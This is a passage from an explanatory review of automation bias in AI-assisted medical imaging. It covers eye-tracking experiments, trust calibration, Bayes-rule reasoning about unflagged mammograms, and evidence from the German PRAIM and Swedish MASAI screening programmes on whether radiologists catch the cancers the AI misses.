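| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 0.33 |
| Share of breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 0.13 |

Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and the low coverage in both conditions partly supports this view. Without AI, the radiologists detected more than four-fifths of the cancers although their fixations covered only about a ninth of the breast, so they cannot have been inspecting it piece by piece. Brunyé and colleagues describe a model in which experts take in the whole image at first glance and then look closely at whatever seems abnormal. If the area that readers stopped covering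 was plainly normal tissue, they lost nothing by ignoring it.

Some of it may have contained a faint cancer that the tool had also missed. Gommers and colleagues' main results cannot rule this out, because they combine all 75 cancers whether or not the AI had marked them. If the tool had missed eight, the twelve radiologists would have read those cancers 96 times in total, and a drop of 30 percentage points in their detection rate would have meant about 29 fewer detections. Total detections rose by 50, from 735 to 785, so a gain of 79 on the other cancers would have hidden that loss.

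*Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that radiologists spent less time on examinations the AI rated low-risk and more on those it rated medium to high. Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured them. This reassurance saves time when the score is right, but a cancer the AI has missed is likely to be in an examination with a low score.

However, the radiologists chose when to turn on the AI's region markers, and they tended to cover more of the breast before doing so. They therefore still did part of their search independently. Ueda and colleagues' readers similarly had to commit to an answer before seeing the tool's boxes. Gommers and colleagues are now testing whether AI information should appear when the reader opens an examination or only on request.

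### Does coverage affect what people find?

A tool also narrowed viewers' gaze in a colonoscopy experiment. For *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 21 participants 29 short videos with and without a commercial tool that draws boxes around suspected polyps. With the tool, the median distance their eyes travelled fell from 249 to 233 centimetres. In videos with false alarms but no polyps, it fell from 369 to 330 centimetres.

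Troya and colleagues suggest that participants were waiting for a box to appear, which could be efficient but could also lead them to miss a polyp the tool had not detected. The experiment had little chance of showing such misses because nearly all the polyps were easy to see. Participants found a median of 16 of the 17 both with and without the tool. The tool's only measured effect on accuracy was an increase, from four to six, in the median number of videos in which participants mistook normal tissue for a polyp.

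There is better evidence that looking more widely can help people find disease. The review of lung studies found a strong association between coverage and correct detections, although readers' skill might explain both. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports a randomized trial, which avoids that problem. An eye tracker followed endoscopists' gaze, and the system guided them toward the outer parts of the image. The endoscopists found adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer, in 53.3% of patients with guidance and 39.2% without it, with similar observation times.

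The trial did not test what happens when a tool misses a lesion, and the guidance made no clear difference to the detection of advanced adenomas. A colonoscopy image also moves, unlike a mammogram, so a polyp at the edge may be visible only briefly. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a narrower search is harmless.

### Simulated tools and unmarked targets

Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, studied omissions directly, using an artificial search task modelled on screening mammography. In earlier experiments, where half of the images contained a target, people using CAD had been more likely to miss the targets it left unmarked. Drew and colleagues found that this effect grew when targets were rare. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, even without CAD, as the vision researcher Wolfe notes in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging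 (2025). In this task, CAD made the problem worse.

The loss did not appear with interactive CAD, which generally assesses a location only when the user asks. A user who has to choose a location first cannot take an absence of marks to mean that the whole image is clear. The result comes from an artificial task, but it agrees with the evidence that readers are safer when they search before seeing the tool's output.

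An experiment with chest radiographs found the opposite effect on coverage. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 images, first with boxes from a simulated AI and then, at least two weeks later, without them. On images with a correctly boxed lesion, the boxes increased reading time by 4.9 seconds and lung coverage by 10.5 percentage points. The radiologists also looked at the lesion sooner and for longer.

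The boxes may not have caused the wider search. Radiologists always saw them in the first session, and they may simply have read faster when the images came round again. These gaze results also exclude the 24 lesions that the simulated AI missed. The published sensitivities make it possible to work out how many of those each radiologist found:

| | Boxed lesions found without boxes (of 96) | Boxed lesions found with boxes (of 96) | Omitted lesions found without boxes (of 24) | Omitted lesions found with boxes (of 24) |
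|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67 | 80 | 14 | 17 |
| Radiologist 2 | 79 | 95 | 16 | 2 |
| Radiologist 3 | 61 | 82 | 11 | 13 |

Together, the three radiologists caught 44% of the lesions that the simulated AI omitted, compared with 57% when they read unaided. Radiologist 2, who followed the AI almost completely, accounted for the whole drop. The other two caught slightly more of these lesions with the AI's boxes displayed, even though the session without boxes came later, when any memory of the images would have helped.

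Radiologist 2 was also the fastest reader and covered the least lung, but a failed search may not explain the misses. When reading without boxes, the same radiologist found 16 of the 24 omitted lesions despite covering even less of the lung, at least on images with boxed lesions. An appendix to the preprint (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that on eight images where the AI had missed a lesion and drawn no box, this radiologist covered 41% of the lung in one session and 62% in the other. The session labels conflict with those in the main results, so it is unclear whether the boxes narrowed or widened the search.

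### A failed search or a changed judgement

Mammography readers and colonoscopy viewers looked around less with a tool, and readers in the mammography and chest experiments spent longer on lesions. These results do not establish that readers miss the lesions a tool has missed because they fail to look at them. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, which showed the clearest loss, readers also recalled fewer healthy cases. This is at least as strong a sign that they applied a stricter threshold for recall as the small change in fixations is that they searched less well.

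Tracking readers' gaze on the cancers the AI omitted would be much more informative. If the median results in that experiment held for all 140 readings of the 14 omissions, readers missed the cancer about 40 times without AI and 85 times with it. By Kundel and Nodine's proportions, about 12 of the 40 misses would be search errors. With AI, search errors would rise to about 57 if its only effect was to make readers fail to look, but would stay near 12 if it only made them dismiss what they saw. Even ten readers should be enough to reveal a difference that large.

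Gommers and colleagues compared search, recognition and decision errors with and without AI and found no significant difference in any of them. But an analysis that combines all cancers might not reveal a rise in search errors on the few the tool missed, especially if its prompts prevented search errors on the rest.

Even a full breakdown would leave some cases ambiguous. A reader reassured by the lack of a prompt might glance at a faint shadow for a third of a second, decide it is harmless and move on. Kundel and Nodine's rule would count this as a failure to recognize the cancer, although the reader had noticed the shadow and judged it by a stricter standard. Brunyé and colleagues recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as asking readers to think aloud or to mark each feature they notice, including those they dismiss.

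## Whether readers' trust matches the tool's miss rate, and attempts to correct it

How thoroughly a reader needs to search an unmarked image depends partly on how often the tool misses disease. Trust calibration is how closely a reader's reliance on a tool matches the tool's reliability. Readers miss disease the tool fails to mark when they rely on it too much, and lose the benefit of its correct prompts when they rely on it too little.

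A tool's miss rate can vary with the score cutoff used, so it is not always clear which rate a reader's trust should match. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* uses data from Norway's screening programme. The AI would miss 1.8% of the cancers found at screening if the programme treated the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores as negative, and 18.5% if it flagged only the 3% with the highest scores.

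Longer follow-up also raises the measured miss rate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) followed women in the UK's National Health Service for 39 months after screening. Google's AI had missed 46% of their cancers and the first human reader had missed 56%. Some of those cancers were probably not visible at the time of screening. The most useful figure for a reader would be the share of visible cancers the tool misses, but that depends on what reviewers consider visible.

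### Asking readers and watching what they do

Many researchers measure trust with a questionnaire. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, and 43% agreed that their AI tool rarely missed clinically important brain haemorrhages. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with their interpretation, but only 3% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

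In several experiments, radiologists often deferred to the tool, although the 3% figure suggests that they hardly ever do. One possible reason is that a missing alert rarely feels like a conflict, because a radiologist who has not noticed a haemorrhage has no impression for the tool to contradict. Readers can also misjudge a tool's miss rate, as the 2004 mammography questionnaires showed.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured both trust and behaviour in 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited from a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short patient descriptions, each paired with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust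 in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They accepted 66% of all recommendations from a system that was right 48% of the time, despite getting feedback after every case. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would have concluded that participants could tell good advice from bad, and would have missed how often they followed the bad advice. The system always recommended something, so the experiment did not test how people respond when a tool finds nothing.

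Other researchers ask readers how confident they are in their own answers. To check whether confidence is justified, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* uses the over–under index:

over–under index = mean confidence − mean accuracy

The index runs from −1, complete underconfidence, to +1, complete overconfidence. A reader who is 90% confident on average and correct 80% of the time scores +0.1.

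How often readers agree with the tool is informative only if researchers separate the cases the tool got right from those it got wrong. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, consultants agreed with the AI in 84% of readings and junior residents in 81%. Cancers that the reader found and the AI missed made up 20.7% of the consultants' disagreements with the AI and 11.6% of the juniors'. This suggests that consultants were better at catching what the AI missed, but the figures do not give a catch rate, because a cancer that both the reader and the AI missed counts as agreement.

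*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 occasions on which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right on 76 of these, including 52 where the AI had missed a fracture. Radiologists can therefore overrule a tool that has found nothing, but the count has a similar gap, because it leaves out any missed fractures that fewer than five of them noticed.

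When the tool misses a cancer, readers who agree with it miss the cancer too, so the agreement rate is 100% minus the catch rate. Readers would have missed some of these cancers without the tool, so only the agreement above that baseline can count as over-reliance. In Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, the agreement rate was 61%, of which 32 percentage points were above the baseline.

### How far an unflagged image should reassure

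Bayes' rule gives the chance that an unflagged examination hides a cancer. If p is the share of women with cancer, s the tool's sensitivity and c its specificity, then:

chance of cancer when unflagged = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

Suppose that 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer and the tool has 86% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On average, it misses 0.84 of the six cancers and leaves about 895 of the 994 healthy women unflagged. Cancer is therefore present in about 0.9 of every 1,000 unflagged examinations.

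In a test set of 1,000 women, half of them with cancer, the same tool would miss 70 cancers and leave 450 healthy women unflagged. Of the 520 unflagged women, 70 would have cancer, or about 13 in 100.

The missing flag is equally strong evidence in both settings, since it divides the odds of cancer by about 6.4. But cancer is so much more common in the test set that an unflagged examination there is more than 140 times as likely to hide one. Results from two real sets of examinations show a similar contrast:

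| Setting | Women with cancer, per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers per 1,000 unflagged examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, worked example | 6 | 86% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Test set, worked example | 500 | 86% | 90% | 135 |
| US screening practice | 8.5 | 92% | 64% | 1.1 |
| Swedish test set | 500 | 69% | 96% | 245 |

The US figures come from *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* and cover women with no previous breast surgery or biopsy markers. The AI gave a low score to 12,324 of their examinations, and 13 of those women had a cancer diagnosed at screening or within the following year. Radiologists found about 0.6 cancers per 1,000 low-scoring examinations, whereas the vendor had estimated 0.25. A reader who took the vendor's estimate literally would trust a low score too much, although the error is less than one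 cancer per 1,000 examinations.

In the Swedish test set from *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, three radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The researchers did not tell them that half of the women had cancer, and had set the AI's threshold at a level meant for ordinary screening. The AI did not flag 482 of the examinations, and 118 of those were from women with cancer.

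With AI, the radiologists' sensitivity after consensus fell from 81% to 75%, and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. In their individual readings, they withdrew 168 suspicions they had recorded without AI and added six. Fifty-seven of the withdrawn suspicions (34%) concerned women with cancer. Cancer is rare in ordinary screening, so withdrawing a suspicion because of a reassuring AI result would be wrong far less often there. The loss of sensitivity in this test set may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same radiologists' trust would suit their daily work.

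### Accurate trust and missed cancers

A reader can judge a tool's reliability correctly and still fail to catch most of what it misses. In the worked example, the tool would leave about 8,954 of 10,000 women unflagged, and about eight of them would have cancer. Suppose one reader searches these examinations carefully and catches five of the eight cancers, while another glances at them and catches two. Leaving false alarms aside, the first reader is right about 99.97% of the unflagged examinations and the second about 99.93%.

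A reader who felt certain that every unflagged examination was healthy, and so caught none of the cancers the tool missed, would score only about +0.001 on the over–under index. The index would hardly register the problem because nearly all unflagged examinations in ordinary screening are healthy, which justifies near-certainty. Searching them carefully is still worthwhile because a missed cancer can do great harm, even though the chance of finding one is small.

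Searching the 8,954 examinations would also take the reader about 62 hours, at 25 seconds each, the median for unprompted cases in Taib and colleagues' experiment. If the reader caught five cancers, that would be more than 12 hours of reading per cancer. Improving trust calibration alone will not persuade a busy reader to spend that time, because the reader may already know that nearly all the examinations are healthy.

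Readers also can't reliably learn the miss rate from their own work. Someone who reads 5,000 examinations a year would see about 30 women with cancer, and the tool would miss about four of the cancers. Even if the reader eventually learned of all four, one year of cases would be consistent with a miss rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

### A separate name for trust in silence

In *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, Karraz and Shahin (2026) define "AI omission trust" as treating the absence of an alert or a low-risk result as positive evidence that the patient is safe, regardless of how often the tool misses disease. They present it as a concept that still needs testing.

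They expect the problem to grow as clinicians come to trust AI more, because people who trust a detector more are more reassured when it flags nothing. But a better detector also misses less. Raising the sensitivity in the worked example from 86% to 95% would cut omissions from 0.84 to 0.3 per 1,000 women. Induced misses would then rise only if the tool caused readers to miss nearly three times as large a share of those omissions.

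Karraz and Shahin distinguish AI omission trust from automation bias, which they define as over-reliance on a recommendation "that is present and evaluable". Skitka and Mosier used an older, broader definition of automation bias that already included omission errors.

Recent work on breast imaging also uses "automation bias" in the broader sense. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, illustrate it with a radiologist who misses a small tumour after quickly signing off a mammogram because the AI found nothing. AuntMinnie quotes Taib and colleagues using the term for their own results, which include the loss in performance when the AI missed a finding. "AI omission trust" is therefore largely a new name for the part of automation bias that concerns omissions.

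The separate name could still be useful, because omission and commission errors may need different remedies. The explanation that reduced commission errors among Skitka's students did not reduce their omission errors.

Karraz and Shahin also argue that this kind of harm leaves no trace of the AI's role, because the tool produced no output to record. But their definition includes low-risk scores, which a hospital can store. The US researchers used stored results to check which of their 18 interval cancers the tool had marked. Such records show that the tool missed a cancer but not whether the radiologist relied on the tool, so it would still be hard to prove that the tool influenced a particular miss.

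### Committing to a judgement first

Karraz and Shahin argue that committing to a judgement before seeing an AI tool's output does not protect clinicians against the tool's misses. They accept that this order reduces over-reliance on recommendations, but they say clinicians have no decision point at which to apply it when the AI finds nothing. In their thought experiment, an AI detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When it flags an image, the radiologist must record an independent assessment before seeing the AI's finding. When it misses a nodule, nothing triggers this requirement, and the radiologist searches less carefully.

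This argument works only if the requirement applies just to flagged images, and in that case the radiologist would know from the request that the AI had found something. A hospital could instead require an assessment of every image before displaying any AI output. The radiologist would then have searched the whole image before learning that the AI had found nothing.

In Ueda and colleagues' experiment, readers examined chest radiographs before seeing the tool's output. Of the cancers they had correctly detected and the tool then missed, they kept all but one of their detections. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, cite another experiment in which people missed fewer cancers when prompts appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when prompts appeared with it.

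Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, found that deciding before seeing the AI's advice gave much less protection. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-like recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope, radiologists who saw the altered advice before deciding followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they decided first, they changed a correct answer to match the altered advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

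The two percentages are hard to compare because the first may include errors that the radiologists would have made without AI, whereas the second counts only correct answers that they changed after seeing the AI's advice. Both cover wrong advice in general, so neither measures the effect of omissions alone. A category is an explicit second opinion, which may be harder to dismiss than a missing mark. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's output may therefore protect readers better when the tool only marks suspicious places than when it gives a verdict.

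Committing to an assessment before seeing the AI output also helps only if readers search properly the first time and don't rely on the tool to resolve doubtful findings. A hospital could check this by comparing these first assessments with readings made when no AI output will follow.

### Warnings that the tool makes mistakes

Kunar and Watson tested whether a warning could reduce over-reliance on CAD, and they counted misses separately for unmarked and incorrectly marked cancers. They taught people without medical training to recognize a few kinds of mass on mammograms. Each of three experiments had 40 participants, half of whom read a message about the benefits of CAD and half about its risks. Among images that contained a mass or cancer, the tool boxed it in 60%, boxed only the wrong place in 20%, and marked nothing in 20%.

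In the first experiment, a mild warning that CAD could cause people to miss a cancer made no significant difference. The second experiment used a stronger warning that the boxes were often incorrect and that participants should ignore them. The comparison group read that CAD had accurately predicted where cancers were and that they should use it.

The strong warning reduced misses when the box was in the wrong place (p = 0.04), although the evidence for this was weak in Kunar and Watson's additional Bayesian analysis. It made no significant difference when the tool left the cancer unmarked (p = 0.45). People who read the warning did not take longer over the images, averaging 1.6 seconds per image compared with 1.7 seconds for those told to use the boxes.

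The third experiment repeated the strong warning but lowered the share of images with cancer from 50% to 10%. The warning no longer reduced misses of either kind, though it did reduce false alarms caused by incorrect boxes. About 21% of unmarked images contained a cancer in the second experiment, compared with about 3% in the third, so participants in the third had more reason to trust the absence of a mark. Readers in ordinary screening would have even more reason to trust it, because cancer is rarer there.

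The wording of the instruction may explain part of the result. Telling readers to ignore the boxes is useful when a box is misplaced, but doesn't help when an image has no boxes. A warning about missed cancers might state how many the tool leaves unmarked and describe what they usually look like. Kunar and Watson did not test such a warning, and radiologists may respond differently from lay people who look at each image for less than two seconds.

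The experiments also had no group that received neither message, so praise for CAD could have caused part of the difference in the second experiment by making people rely on it more. Because everyone used CAD, the experiments cannot show how many cancers participants would have found without it.

### Findings shown only on request

Another approach is to hide the tool's findings until the reader asks about a particular part of the image. In Drew and colleagues' artificial search task, CAD of this kind did not increase misses of unmarked targets. Samulski and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, tried a similar display on real mammograms. When a reader clicked on a suspicious area, the workstation showed the tool's outline and suspicion score for any finding there, and kept findings elsewhere hidden.

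Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms read 120 cases with and without the tool, with the order of the sessions balanced. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that the original screening readers had missed. Mean sensitivity, measured at false-positive rates below 10%, rose from 25.1% without the tool to 34.8% with it, and reading time hardly changed.

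The non-radiologists accounted for most of the improvement, going from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists improved from 24.9% to 29.3%, though one of the four did worse with the tool.

This display prevents readers from concluding that a whole image is clear because it has no marks. But if a reader clicks on a faint tumour that worried them and nothing appears, they may take that as a negative result for that spot and dismiss it.

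The tool had missed seven of the 40 cancers, but Samulski and colleagues did not analyze those seven separately, so this experiment does not test how the tool affected readers' detection of cancers it missed. If readers would have found a quarter of the seven without the tool but none with it, that would have lowered overall sensitivity by 4.4 percentage points. Gains on the other 33 cancers could easily have hidden that loss.

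Samulski and colleagues also used a formula to combine each reader's suspicion score with the tool's score for the same location, counting the tool's score as zero where it had marked nothing. This raised sensitivity to 32.9%, even though the formula lowers the score of every cancer the tool misses. Discounting findings that the tool hasn't marked can therefore improve overall results while making the cancers it misses harder to catch.

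### Heatmaps

Some tools include a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's output. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists read the 200 mammograms unaided, then with the AI's recommendations, and finally with both recommendations and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions.

When radiologists saw the AI's advice first, the share of altered recommendations they followed fell from 36.1% to 17.8% with heatmaps. The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0%. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following altered advice in this condition fell by 44%, compared with 62% in the raw counts. When radiologists decided before seeing the advice, the share of readings in which they abandoned a correct answer fell from 33.9% to 17.2% with heatmaps.

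The heatmap session always came last, so the radiologists may have improved because they already knew the images, as may also have happened with the boxes in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers' method of creating errors may also have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. If they changed only the category and left the heatmap alone, its colours could still have marked a tumour that the altered category rated as less suspicious. When an AI really misses a tumour, its heatmap might show nothing there or highlight harmless tissue elsewhere. The experiment tested wrong advice in general and did not establish that heatmaps help readers catch omissions.

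### Displays of uncertainty

A tool could also warn readers when its result is unreliable. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch strategy that used the AI's uncertainty to decide which examinations radiologists needed to read. The strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 38% when applied to more than 40,000 past examinations, without changing the recall or cancer detection rates. The AI's uncertainty therefore seems informative, but this retrospective test could not show how radiologists would respond to seeing it.

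At the RSNA conference in December 2026, researchers presented an experiment in which readers saw how reliable the system rated its results. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a display with three zones, one for positive results rated reliable, one for negative results rated reliable, and one for uncertain cases, in which radiologists should rely on their own assessment.

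| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The negative predictive value is the share of negative readings that are correct. In ordinary screening it would be well above 99% even without AI, so 66.4% means the test set contained a very high proportion of cancers. Specificity did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so there is no sign that radiologists found more cancers simply by recalling more women. The summary above Hall's article gives the sensitivity with the display as 93% instead of 95%. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger studies are needed.

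These results combine all cancers, so they do not show how many of the cancers missed by the AI were caught by the radiologists. The display should help most when the AI misses a cancer but rates the case as uncertain, because the radiologist then has a specific reason to search that image. If the AI misses a cancer and rates its negative result as reliable, the display could make the radiologist less likely to find it, since the radiologist would see an explicit assurance instead of an unmarked image. Testing whether the display helps radiologists catch what the AI misses would require separate results for these two groups of cancers.

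## Screening programmes built on two readers

Researchers running a reading experiment know which cancers the tool missed before anyone reads the images, but in a live screening programme they find out later, if at all. Sometimes a reader recalls a woman whose examination the AI rated low-risk, and a biopsy confirms cancer. If the readers also miss the cancer, it may be found at her next screening or before then as an interval cancer, for instance when she feels a lump.

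A catch rate requires both counts:

catch rate = cancers found in low-rated examinations ÷ (cancers found + visible cancers missed in those examinations)

If readers find 20 cancers in examinations the tool rated low-risk and five more emerge later, the readers have caught 80% of the cancers the tool missed. If 80 more emerge, they have caught 20%. Neither count is informative alone, since 80 later cancers would be a poor result alongside 20 detections but a good one alongside 800.

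The formula should include only cancers that were visible at screening, and many interval cancers were not. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Radiologists who looked back at the screening mammograms saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82. Counting interval cancers can also underestimate misses, because a missed slow-growing tumour may not be found until the next screening or later.

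To learn whether the AI lowered the catch rate, researchers also need to run it on examinations whose readers do not see its results, and measure how often those readers catch what it misses.

### The "normal" tag in German screening

The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and a consensus conference discussed it if either found it suspicious. The AI analysed every examination, but its viewing software showed the results only to radiologists who chose to use it.

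The AI tagged the examinations it rated least suspicious, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the worklist. A "safety net" covered the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these examinations without AI marks. If they judged one unsuspicious, an alert showed the region the AI had flagged and prompted them to reconsider. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor an alert.

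The alert comes after the radiologist has made a judgement, while the tag can influence the reading from the start. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may "exploit automation bias" to reduce unnecessary recalls. The same influence could lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer the AI had missed.

Radiologists spent 43% less time on tagged examinations, averaging 39 seconds compared with 67 for the others. The AI tags the examinations that look most clearly normal, which would probably take less time anyway, so the tag itself may not have made radiologists read faster. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so nobody knows how long radiologists took over similar examinations without the tag.

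The cancer counts are more useful, because the AI had also classified the control group's examinations:

| Examinations the AI classified as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 examinations | 13 | 23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in tagged examinations instead of 20, a shortfall of 45%, which is within the range of losses in the mammography experiments. With so few cancers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

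### Choosing the AI case by case

The shortfall might also result from how examinations entered the two groups. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and an examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report from that viewer. According to Eisemann and colleagues, some radiologists preferred the AI viewer for tagged examinations and a standard viewer for the rest. This may be because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study.

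Suppose a radiologist opened a tagged examination, noticed a faint shadow and switched to the standard viewer to enlarge it. If the other reader also used a standard viewer, the cancer would count towards the control group, and the AI group would appear to have missed a cancer that a radiologist had caught despite the tag. Eisemann and colleagues do not report that this happened, but the preference they describe suggests that radiologists could see the tag before choosing a viewer.

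The AI group recalled 13% more women with tagged examinations, which suggests that the tag did not reassure radiologists. But it recalled 31% more women with untagged examinations, so radiologists who used the AI may have recalled more women in general and held back somewhat when they saw a tag. The alerts explain some, but not most, of the extra recalls on untagged examinations.

For 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other did not see the AI's results. If the tag did cause misses, this arrangement would have prevented some of them. A programme in which both readers saw every tag could have more of them.

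Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI's vendor, corrected their main results for differences between readers and between examinations. After correction, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with a similar recall rate. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting an alert. Even if the tag caused all 16 missing detections, the programme would still have found many more cancers with the AI.

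PRAIM's researchers cannot yet calculate a catch rate because they still have to follow the women for two to three years to count interval cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites earlier data in which the German programme detected about 70% of cancers, even with double reading. At that rate, roughly 700 cancers would have been missed in the AI group. If ten of them were visible on tagged examinations, the radiologists caught two-thirds of the cancers the AI missed on those examinations, but only one in six if 100 were visible.

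### One reader for most women in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read examinations that the AI system, Transpara, scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

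Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told not to turn on the AI's marks until the end of the reading. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 had no marks, so for these the AI gave only a reassuring score.

The trial's interval-cancer results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*:

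| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The interval-cancer rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This met the trial's goal of ruling out a 20% increase.

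This trial is the best evidence that screening with an AI tool can be safe overall even though the tool misses some cancers, but it does not show that readers caught those cancers. If AI support prevented 30 interval cancers and led to 19 others by falsely reassuring radiologists, the trial would still show 11 fewer interval cancers.

Invasive lobular cancers did not follow the overall trend. Radiologists found 31 with AI and 40 without it, although the difference could be due to chance. These tumours can be subtle on mammograms and are more likely than most to become interval cancers. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI tends to give them low scores, but cited an earlier study that does not support this.

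### The six cancers with low scores

An interim report on the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, breaks down the cancers in the AI group by score:

| AI score | Radiologists per examination | Examinations | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 |
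| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 |

Six cancers in 30,464 low-scoring examinations is about one in 5,000. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assumed, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours reading these examinations to find one cancer.

Radiologists therefore sometimes find cancers that the AI has scored low, even when they read alone and can see the score. But they may not have seen all six cancers on the mammograms, because about a quarter of recalls in the single-read group were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

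The catch rate for all scores below 10 can be roughly estimated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the same version of Transpara gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10. If the same were true in MASAI, about 45 of its 82 interval cancers scored below 10. Radiologists found 36 cancers with scores below 10, which scales up to about 48 for the whole trial. They would have caught about half of the cancers scored below 10, or about three-quarters if only 31% of the interval cancers were visible, as in the Swiss review.

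This estimate is probably too high for true omissions. Examinations scoring 8 or 9 could have marks, which may have helped radiologists find some of the 30 cancers in that group. The Norwegian programme also used two readers without AI, while double reading with AI support in MASAI should have caught more of the cancers scoring 10, leaving a larger share of the interval cancers with lower scores.

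MASAI has no unaided rate for comparison, because the researchers did not run the AI on the control group's examinations. Since the women were assigned at random, that group should contain a similar number of cancers that the AI would have scored from 1 to 7. Scoring the control examinations would show how many of these cancers two radiologists find without AI. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms for reanalysis with newer versions of the AI. Even with that comparison, a lower detection rate in the AI group could be due to having one fewer reader, the reassuring score, or both.

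Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the AI had not increased false alarms. That is evidence against commission errors but not against omission errors, which could rise even if false alarms stayed the same or fell. They also warned that radiologists could come to rely too much on AI if studies show that it is safe.

### Examinations that nobody reads

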